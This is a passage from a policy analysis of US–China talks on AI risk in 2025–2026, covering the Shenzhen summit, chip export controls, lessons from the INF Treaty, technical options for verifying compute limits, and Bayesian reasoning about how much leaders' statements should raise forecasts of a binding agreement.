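Unlike the 2024 talks, which had no name and no published date for a second round, the new dialogue has two names, and both governments gave a month for its next exchange. A public date makes a cancellation easier to notice and therefore more embarrassing. But the governments set no date for finishing an agreement, so they could meet on time every year without drafting any rules.

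Putting finance and trade officials in charge may be a more important change. The Geneva delegations came from the middle ranks of government, whereas He Lifeng is a vice premier and Bessent a member of the cabinet. They also meet for trade consultations, which had reached their eighth round by September, and they spoke again in November. AI talks attached to that process are less likely to lapse for lack of someone to arrange the next meeting, as seems to have happened after Geneva.

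These officials may also be more willing to bargain. Cory Combs of Trivium China, a research firm, told DigiChina that the Treasury puts national security first but does not dismiss the benefits of Chinese investment as easily as other American agencies do. Combs was discussing investment, however, and Bessent has limited powers over AI. He told CNBC in May that decisions about selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China belonged to the Commerce Department, according to The Daily Signal. He cannot by himself offer China the relief from chip controls that it has wanted since Woodside.

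The arrangement also exposes AI safety talks to trade disputes. In the November 6 call, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua. If the truce collapsed, Beijing could suspend the AI Dialogue along with the other consultations, much as it suspended nuclear talks in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments could reduce that risk by giving the dialogue its own officials. China's September list puts AI and trade under separate headings, but two days earlier the commerce ministry had said it would handle follow-up work through the trade mechanism.

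The talks could also lack expertise, as the Asia Society thought the Geneva talks did. Moving the talks to the Treasury adds authority but little skill in testing AI. Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models would require specialists, and neither government has said publicly which ones it would send.

Bessent told Brown that he wanted "safe acceleration" and that responsibility for safety lay with the people at the companies. He did not present the talks as a way to slow AI down. When asked about executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." A government that would rather advise its AI companies than regulate them has little reason to negotiate binding limits with China.

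## Shenzhen, November 2026: humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during the APEC leaders' meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that it was their third meeting of the year. They issued no joint statement on AI. Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, and according to China's readout, Xi called for AI to stay under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions. Such an agreement would go well beyond anything Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

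### Trump on guardrails and regulation

Trump spoke about AI to the APEC leaders on the day he met Xi. "We oppose any form of robust regulation", he told them, according to White House press pool reports carried in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* reports that he vowed to block any "globalist regulation". These may be two transcriptions of the same words, but the difference matters because opposing "globalist" regulation leaves room for a bilateral deal with China, while opposing all "robust" regulation rules out almost any binding limit, including a bilateral one. Trump also said that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully.

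Trump said that he and Xi had agreed in their talks that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) used the phrase "minimum guardrails" and reported that Trump had talked about superintelligence without defining it. Neither phrase makes clear what the presidents had in mind, because a guardrail could be anything from a shared method of testing models to a ban on certain weapons.

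Trump's claim in November that Xi favoured guardrails contradicted what he had said on September 24. He rejected guardrails that day and added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi called for AI to stay under human control that same day, so Trump's account of Xi's views was unreliable then. His November claim is easier to believe because China published something close to it.

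### The Chinese readout

Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

The readout attributes this sentence to Xi alone. The only new agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship. It quotes Trump on Taiwan and on keeping relations stable, but not on AI. Beijing had handled AI the same way after Busan.

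The sentence covers AI in general, so it could apply to a weapon or to a program that runs a power grid. The readout does not mention armed forces. Xi did not explain who would exercise the control or how.

Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches. They disagreed about regulation, but Xi was not asking anyone to slow down. According to IANS, he told the APEC leaders that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged them to use AI to upgrade their industries.

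### Bessent's account

Bessent spoke to CNBC on November 20, after returning from China. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's name for AI). He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne reported that he ranked the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

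No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). As of early December, there was no public sign that Beijing had confirmed or denied it. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

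The presidents did issue a written text on other subjects that day, a "Declaration toward Peace" with Vladimir Putin. It repeated the 1985 sentence on nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. The declaration's other subjects include UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts, according to Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

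The declaration by the three nuclear powers does not mention human control over weapons, though it would have been a natural place to do so, especially since it asked so little of its signatories. Russia may be the reason, since its diplomats had told the UN a year earlier that such commitments were premature. But Trump and Xi could still have published a sentence of their own, as Biden and Xi did in Lima, and they did not.

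Bessent is a reasonably well-placed witness. He leads the American side of the AI talks, and he knew enough about the meeting to tell CNBC which subjects had not come up. He also doesn't usually play down the rivalry. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). But he had a motive to play up whatever the presidents said, because the trip had produced "few tangible victories", in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's words.

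Bessent's account and the Chinese one may describe the same exchange. Xi may have said that people should always control AI and Trump agreed, with Bessent then applying the point to the armed forces. Or the presidents may have talked about weapons specifically, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish a promise that would affect its own military programmes. The public record does not show which happened. Only if they discussed weapons is there a military agreement for China to keep, and China could later deny it with few consequences.

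An unwritten understanding also depends heavily on the two men who reached it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng. A later American president could reasonably say they did not know what Trump had agreed to.

### How the wording differs from Lima's

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported the agreement | Both governments, in nearly identical words | Bessent, in a television interview |
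| Which decisions it covers | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions that SI makes", or only "major" actions |
| What people must do | Keep "control" | Be "involved" |

The Shenzhen version covers far more than the Lima one. Conventional forces have many uses for AI, such as finding targets in drone video, planning attacks and steering groups of drones. Restricting those uses would require both armed forces to give something up, so the Shenzhen promise would be more impressive than Lima's if both governments had made it in writing.

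But "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Taken literally, Bessent's first phrase even means that the AI makes the decision and people take some part in it. There is no better text to go on, though it may be unfair to read a television remark as closely as a treaty.

Suppose an army's software analyzes drone video and labels forty vehicles as enemy rocket launchers. It shows them to an officer one at a time, each with a picture and a confidence score. The officer has ten seconds for each and approves all forty strikes in under seven minutes. The army's government could say it had kept the agreement, because a human authorized every strike and could have refused any one. The other government could answer that nobody can check a target in ten seconds, so the software, not the officer, had made the decisions.

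They could also argue over whether the action was "major". Each strike destroys a single vehicle, but losing forty launchers might decide a battle. If the rule applies only to the attack as a whole, a general could satisfy it by ordering the attack the evening before. The software could then choose and hit the targets without further human approval.

Negotiators could close some of these gaps by specifying what the officer must be shown and for how long. But armies use such software largely because it is fast. At two minutes per target, the same forty decisions would take eighty minutes, and by then the launchers could have moved. An army that feared its enemy was allowing ten seconds would be reluctant to allow two minutes. The enemy could not easily reassure it, because outsiders watching the strikes could not tell how long each decision had taken.

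China may prefer a loose reading for another reason. Under the narrow definition of an autonomous weapon that it used in 2023, an officer who could call off an attack might count as enough human involvement, even if he had not approved the attack. American officials might not object, since the United States opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons. The two governments might find it easy to agree on a principle that let both do what they already planned.

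### Restrictions on chips and AI exports

On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent the use of chips they cannot import. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) described the measures as limiting the remote access that several countries could provide.

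Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, had found in September that the licensed chips were still not selling. If Chinese developers were getting few chips under licence, computing power rented abroad was probably worth more to them, and the new restrictions may hurt them more than another ban on sales would have.

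On October 16, China's commerce ministry had proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

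A sceptic can argue that these measures show what the two governments really want. Governments can easily say that humans should be involved in military decisions, but chip restrictions reduce American companies' sales, and Chinese companies may lose customers because of export controls. Both governments accepted those costs to gain or protect an advantage in AI. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview in which he announced the agreement, and said the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Governments that think this way will want the fastest military AI they can get, and a strict rule on human involvement would slow it down. The restrictions may also reduce the goodwill that negotiators need. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal would test the détente.

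The opposing case is that rivals often bargain while they compete. Bessent argued that the agreement on humans in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". There is some logic in that, since the United States can deny China chips and still not want a Chinese computer to start a battle by mistake. Jake Sullivan had similarly defended the Lima affirmation as a sign that the two countries could "manage risk in vital areas" despite competing, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

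China's draft export controls are partly consistent with its statements on AI risk. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. A government worried about losing control of AI might well restrict exports of the most capable systems, but it would also do so if it wanted to keep its best technology at home. The draft does not show which motive matters more.

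The case for bargaining is the stronger one on joint statements. Xi endorsed a principle with Biden in Lima despite chip restrictions, and a country can limit a rival's computers while agreeing with it on how both may use theirs. The case is less convincing on binding rules, because the statements Biden and Xi made while competing did not lead to any. Competition matters most when negotiators must choose between a loose rule and a strict one, since each side will fear that the time its own officers spend checking targets benefits the other side more.

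### The action plan and the meeting in Miami

In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to "map out an action plan" for building what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua. Xi said the key was to take concrete action on what the presidents had already agreed. The readout gives no date for the plan and does not say whether it will cover AI. The plan could give officials the instructions on AI that they did not receive in September, or it could only list the existing dialogues.

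Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably take up much of the meeting. Their trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027, and they have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country. BigGo Finance reported that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, but a later AsiaOne report implies that they still have to settle its future in Miami.

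The Board of Trade held its first meeting, by video, on November 13, and a working group on agriculture is due to follow. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that both sides might want to start with farm trade because it was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Trump has a domestic reason to start there, after Republican losses in farming states in the midterm elections.

The G20 itself is unlikely to produce much on AI. In July, delegates said American negotiators wanted to narrow the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade", and one complained that the Americans treated the summit as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi" (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*).

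The two presidents could still act on AI on their own. If both governments published Bessent's sentence in matching words, China would have confirmed it, and the agreement would be about as firm as the Lima agreement. The presidents could go further by telling officials to define "involved" and "major" by a set date. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

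## Which conditions of 1985 to 1987 exist between the US and China now

Seven conditions helped Reagan and Gorbachev turn the Geneva statement's loose support for a missile agreement into a treaty. As of early December 2026, only one clearly exists between the United States and China on AI.

| Condition | 1985–1987 | US and China on AI, 2025–2026 | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negotiation with a draft text | Rival proposals on the same missiles since 1981 | A dialogue "to exchange views", with no draft | Absent |
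| An object that can be counted | Missiles and launchers | Chips and large data centres, but not models or decisions | Partly present |
| A means of checking | Satellites and on-site inspections | Satellites for large sites; most other methods are experimental | Partly present |
| Something each side can trade away | Missiles in place or on the way | Chips, rare earths and tariffs | Present |
| Officials with a mandate | Negotiators with orders to speed up | Senior officials with no public instructions to draft limits | Partly present |
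| A leader able to win ratification | Gorbachev, and Reagan in May 1988 | Xi almost certainly; Trump untested | Partly present |
| Governments that own what they limit | Yes | Companies own the leading models; governments own military systems | Absent, except for military systems |

The list is based on one successful treaty, so another treaty might be possible without some of these conditions. The US and the Soviet Union did not have all seven at the Geneva summit either. They had not yet agreed on how to verify a missile ban, which their negotiators worked out over the following two years.

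### Drafts, trades and owners

The condition most clearly missing now is a draft treaty. Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a cap on AI, a ban or even a definition of the systems a treaty would cover. Bessent hinted in November that the agenda could grow, saying that as the technology advances, "so will the need to engage in new areas of risk management", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. He could have meant limits on AI, but he could just as easily have meant more warnings and shared tests.

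The two governments have things to trade. In Busan they exchanged relief from tariffs and export controls, and Ng reported that they were still arguing over AI chips when the presidents met in Shenzhen. So far they have kept chips out of the AI talks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to connect the two subjects. If American officials could verify how foreign buyers used advanced chips, the United States might sell more of them and still achieve the security aims behind its bans. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn what China used it for. Beijing might well refuse, since its security officials already dislike depending on American chips and would presumably object even more to monitored ones.

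Bessent and He Lifeng outrank the officials who held the 2024 talks, but neither president has publicly told them to negotiate limits. Xi could easily get a treaty ratified, while Trump would need 67 votes if every senator voted, so he would need support from both parties. Like Reagan, he might win over hawks who would distrust the same text from a Democrat. But he says he opposes robust regulation, and he leaves office in January 2029. The SALT II negotiators lost time when a new president brought different proposals.

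Ownership is the other large difference. Private companies built American missiles in the 1980s, but the government owned all those it gave up. Today companies own the most advanced American models, so domestic laws would be needed to bind them, and they could lobby against the treaty. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists had already turned Congress against AI rules by arguing that strict ones would help China.

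Private ownership makes a treaty slower and more contentious but doesn't rule one out, since governments have made treaties about private industry before. The Kigali Amendment restricts gases that companies make and sell. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the US and China have both joined, lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants.

### Why inspection can block a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are so expensive that both sides would usually be better off agreeing on the likely outcome and saving the money. Fear of secret cheating is not a full explanation, because a government can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to attack the country they are inspecting.

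In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches. A deal has to pass two tests. The first is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, this condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal is worth to the two sides together, compared with its collapse. G is what the cheater gains by becoming newly armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the deal ends if the arming succeeds and becomes known or if the monitor detects it first. If S is 10, G is 30, k is 1 and λ is one in five, the monitor must detect at least three in eight unfinished attempts. If G rises to 40, it must detect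 at least five in eight.

The second test is that inspections must not reveal too much. If the watching state learns enough about its rival's weaknesses, it may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. The first test therefore sets a minimum level of openness and the second a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection system can satisfy both governments. Coe and Vaynman reach similar results when both states can arm.

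In the model, rivals could make a deal however tempting it was to cheat, as long as inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. A fierce AI race would therefore raise the level of monitoring that each side demanded, but it would prevent a treaty only if that much monitoring revealed too many secrets.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily see under construction, but not armies or air forces. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because it did not want others to learn how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces because inspectors could learn there how to overthrow him, though he no longer had weapons to hide.

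The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles fit the pattern too. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. American officials later realized they could not accept such inspections themselves. In the second round they designed narrower ones, including a sensor for a Soviet missile factory. The sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

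Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their officers opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. This change of view came more from politics than from technology, which supports the case against putting verification first. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that two rivals must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. That argument is strong for AI, because neither government has proposed a limit, so verification cannot have blocked one. But they may have proposed none partly because compliance would be hard to check.

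### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

Developers train the largest AI models in data centres that hold thousands of chips. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The trade-off between openness and security is harsher for AI than it was for missiles, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model, while one who examined a Pershing missile could not take it away.

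By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, large data centres are in some ways good candidates for inspection, because they are few and conspicuous and civilian companies run most of them. But the same chips can train a banned model, answer customers' questions or work for an intelligence agency, so an inspector has to look closely to tell permitted work from prohibited. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the underlying dilemma for governments, which want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. China's secrecy adds to the difficulty. Outsiders can learn a good deal about American data centres from building permits and company documents, but one estimate of the world's large data centres probably missed many Chinese ones. Washington would therefore need inspections more than Beijing would, and inspections would expose more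 of what Beijing keeps secret.

Baker and colleagues divide the task in two. A checker must confirm that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and must also confirm that nobody is using large numbers of chips in secret. They describe six ways to gather evidence:

- security features built into chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
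- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A country could probably evade the first three until researchers made substantial progress. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, and a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to Washington would risk prosecution as a spy.

Some of that research is under way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, the type of chip Trump cleared for sale to China. He fitted a detector only to current recorded during permitted activity, when the chip was idle or running a finished model, so that it would flag anything different. It caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous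 test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Kimpson's probe has the same advantage as the missile factory sensor, because a record of electric current should reveal much less about a model than a search of its files would. But a dishonest operator could corrupt the calibration data by secretly training a model while the inspectors recorded "permitted" work. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to 340 periods of permitted work in the calibration data, the detector missed every period in one run of hidden training. It also raised no extra false alarms on permitted work, so the inspectors would not have had that warning. He tested only one chip and a very small model, against an operator who did not adapt to the detector, and a large data centre would be a much harder test.

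Each government would also distrust monitoring equipment that the other supplied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a group of chips and the outside world without relying on processors that both sides must trust. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a checker can rerun a job on a finished model and match the declared output bit for bit. But the checker must know the hardware, the software versions and the weights, and the weights are what the developer most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest running such checks on small groups of chips that both sides physically guard. That could work if each side trusted the guards and the building, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have not yet built many of the technologies involved.

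Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most, including on-chip meters that count calculations, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If companies began now, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and late 2034. Ansari thinks the meters need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces, a standard he takes from international nuclear inspections.

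### What could be checked today

Satellites can find the largest data centres without any government's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The estimate is based on a test in which an image-recognition program found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. A site with 1,000 such chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

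Satellites could help to enforce a high limit on the number of calculations in a training run but would be of little use for a low one. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training runs above a certain size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a secret site with 10,000 chips could exceed the lowest limit in three days but would need about eight years to exceed the highest.

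A determined government could evade even a high limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a site with 100,000 could exceed the highest limit in less than ten months. Purchase records narrow down which chips could be at such a site, because the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Further tracing could account for most of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

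The table applies these findings to four rules that the two countries might consider.

| Possible rule | Could the other country check it today? | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every data centre above 10 megawatts | Mostly, by satellite, unless a government hides one | Few |
| No training above a set size in declared data centres | Only with inspectors or sensors on site, using experimental methods | Code, data and weights |
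| Safety tests before a model's release | Only if the developer can prove that it released the model it had tested | Weights |
| Human involvement in military decisions | No | Military plans and weaknesses |

The two governments have come closest to agreeing on the last rule, though it is the hardest to check, and neither has proposed the first, which is the easiest to check.

### Where AI may be easier than missiles

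In 1985 each superpower wanted to remove weapons that the other had aimed at it or its allies. Much of the current American and Chinese concern about AI involves criminals, terrorists and accidents, which could make some rules easier to agree on. A government gains little when a gang uses its country's models to attack a bank, so it has little reason to cheat on a rule against such misuse. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, G is small, so the other side can accept weaker monitoring.

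This would help a binding rule that made developers protect their models from theft, or test them for dangerous hacking skills before release. But many Chinese developers publish their weights, and they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Beijing might have to choose between a strict rule and open publication, a business strategy that has served its companies well.

A serious accident could change that calculation. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. But the timing of such a shock is unpredictable, and a government that suspected its rival of causing the accident might speed up its own AI development instead.

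The United States and China also have a principle to build on, the Lima principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In this respect they are ahead of Reagan and Gorbachev, whose sentence on nuclear war did not identify anything to limit. Neither government has much wish to break the Lima principle, so both might accept it as a treaty article without inspections. That would make it one of the more achievable rules, but it would not address most of the dangers of AI.

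### Where AI may be harder

AI changes much faster than missiles did. By Ansari's figures, the computing power used to train the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow about seventeenfold in the time between the Geneva statement and the INF Treaty. A definition drafted in the first month could be out of date by the signing. More efficient methods also let developers achieve the same abilities with fewer chips, so a limit would have to fall over time, towards sizes too small for satellites to detect. Negotiators could include a procedure for updating the treaty, but these can be slow. Governments took seven years from the first proposal to add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol.

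Both governments also believe they are in a race. In May 2026 Bessent said China was second in AI and "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. A country that believes it is far ahead will be reluctant to stop, and a country in second place may suspect that any equal limit is meant to keep it there.

China has long made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. As The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) explains, Beijing says its arsenal is too far behind those of the United States and Russia to belong in arms talks. In October 2026 Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, rejected Trump's idea of three-way talks for that reason and said the United States had a special responsibility to disarm first. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 620 warheads in January, compared with 5,042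 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia.

This position may be softening. When Xi met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, he did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese were willing to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, about 40 percent of its stockpile. If his account is accurate, China has set a specific condition for stopping, which is how bargaining often starts. But Trump is the only source for this, and he called such a cut "a hard thing". The two countries last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, although officials have met quietly this year to discuss American allegations that China has resumed nuclear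 testing.

China's nuclear argument may apply only partly to AI. An eightfold gap in warheads is easy to measure and takes a long time to close, whereas the two countries can disagree about who leads in AI and by how much. China might find an equal limit more acceptable if it thought it had nearly caught up. The United States might then find the limit more attractive too, because it would have less of a lead to lose.

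### The age of the Lima affirmation

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty 747 days after their Geneva statement. On December 3, 2026, 747 days after the Lima affirmation, the US and China had no treaty and were not negotiating one.

The US–China process is clearly slower than the US–Soviet one was, partly because the United States changed presidents two months after Lima. Within 324 days of Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev were in Reykjavik bargaining over how many missiles each side could keep, whereas American and Chinese officials were not holding talks on AI in early October 2025, 324 days after Lima.

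The number 747 has no special significance, however. The Geneva statement also endorsed cuts in strategic weapons, and the treaty on those took more than five and a half years. The missile treaty took six years, counting from Reagan's zero option in 1981. The count for AI also depends on the starting point. The promise of talks made at Woodside passed 747 days in December 2025, before the present dialogue existed, while the agreement on the incident channel will not reach 747 days until October 2028. Under the five-year test applied to the earlier declarations, the period for the Lima affirmation ends in November 2029.

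## How much a statement should change a forecast

American and Chinese presidents have made, or reportedly made, four main sets of statements on AI, at Woodside, Lima, Washington and Shenzhen. A forecaster has to decide how much each should raise the estimated chance of binding rules. Probability theory gives an exact method, but most of the inputs are guesses.

### Bayes' rule

The method is Bayes' rule, named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A 3 percent chance, for example, means odds of 3 to 97. The rule is:

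odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the chance of a binding agreement on AI is 3 percent before any statement, and leaders are 1.5 times as likely to make a certain statement when an agreement is coming as when it is not. After the statement, the odds of an agreement are 3/97 times 1.5, or about 0.046. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 4.4 percent. If leaders were 5 times as likely to make the statement when an agreement is coming, the probability would be 13.4 percent.

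Counting hypothetical cases gives the same result. In a set of 1,000 pairs of rival governments, 30 will reach an agreement and 970 will not. Leaders make the statement in 60 percent of the 30 cases, which is 18, and in 40 percent of the 970, which is 388. An agreement therefore follows 18 of the 406 statements, or 4.4 percent. Most of the statements come from pairs that will not reach an agreement, because there are so many more of those pairs.

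A forecaster who raises an estimate when presidents speak about AI risk must also lower it when they have a good opportunity to speak and do not. In the same example, 594 pairs make no statement, and 12 of them, or 2 percent, reach an agreement. Trump and Xi had five known contacts in 2025, and neither government reported any discussion of AI's dangers, which should have lowered forecasts slightly.

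The starting probability can matter as much as the statement, so two people can agree about what a summit meant and still disagree widely about the chance of a treaty. Someone who began at 9 percent would move to 12.9 percent with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and to 33 percent with a ratio of 5.

### Counting the same news twice

If the four sets of statements were independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be about 5.1. Together they would raise a 3 percent chance to 13.5 percent, as much as one strong sign would.

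This calculation is right only if each statement adds new information. Someone who reads an election result in four newspapers that all copied one agency's report has only one source. The ratio for a later statement should reflect how likely leaders were to make it given what they had already said. If the three statements after Woodside had a ratio of only 1.1 each, the combined ratio would be about 2 and the forecast would rise to 5.8 percent.

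The statements on AI overlap considerably. The dialogue announced in September 2026 revived the talks promised at Woodside. In Washington and Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, extending an idea he had accepted in Lima for nuclear weapons. The incident channel and the military principle that Bessent reported were new, so the later statements deserve some weight. But all four statements may simply reflect both governments' wish to look responsible while they compete. If so, they are poor evidence that a limit is coming.

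A forecaster also needs to count what governments do between summits. In September 2026 Stan reported that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI. That request lowers the chance of a multilateral rule but matters less for a bilateral one. If a forecast has a fixed end date, the chance of an agreement should usually fall with each month that passes without negotiations.

### Why three in eleven is not a likelihood ratio

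Three of the eleven earlier declarations led to a binding agreement within five years, so the chance of an agreement after a declaration is 27 percent. A likelihood ratio instead compares how often leaders made declarations before agreements with how often they made them when no agreement followed. To calculate it, researchers would also need the cases in which leaders made no declaration.

The table shows why those cases matter. The first row comes from the earlier declarations, and the other two rows are invented.

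| | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders made a declaration | 3 | 8 |
| No declaration, if quiet failures are rare | 7 | 12 |
| No declaration, if quiet failures are common | 7 | 92 |

Agreement followed three of the eleven declarations whether quiet failures are rare or common, so a declaration puts the forecast at 27 percent either way. If quiet failures are rare, 10 of 30 cases, or 33 percent, end in agreement. Leaders made declarations before 30 percent of the agreements and 40 percent of the failures, a ratio of 0.75, so a declaration lowers the forecast from 33 to 27 percent. If quiet failures are common, only 10 of 110 cases, or 9 percent, end in agreement. The ratio is then 3.75, and a declaration triples the forecast from 9 to 27 percent.

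Some agreements that followed no joint declaration are easy to find, such as the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. It is much harder to count the periods in which two governments shared a danger but their leaders declared nothing and nobody drafted a treaty. A researcher could list pairs of rivals, dangerous technologies and five-year periods before looking at any outcomes, then record for each case whether the leaders made a declaration and whether an agreement followed. Cases with neither are probably common, so declarations in general are probably a good sign, but nobody can estimate the size of the effect from the successes alone.

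### Famous successes and well-timed speeches

Any list of past declarations made from memory will overstate how often they lead to treaties. Suppose leaders make 100 declarations and 10 lead to treaties. If historians remember nine of those 10 but only 27 of the other 90, the success rate will appear to be 25 percent instead of 10 percent.

A detailed declaration is strong evidence for outsiders when it reveals private progress, as Nixon's announcement did in May 1971. But the announcement should hardly have changed Kissinger's forecast, because he had done the private bargaining.

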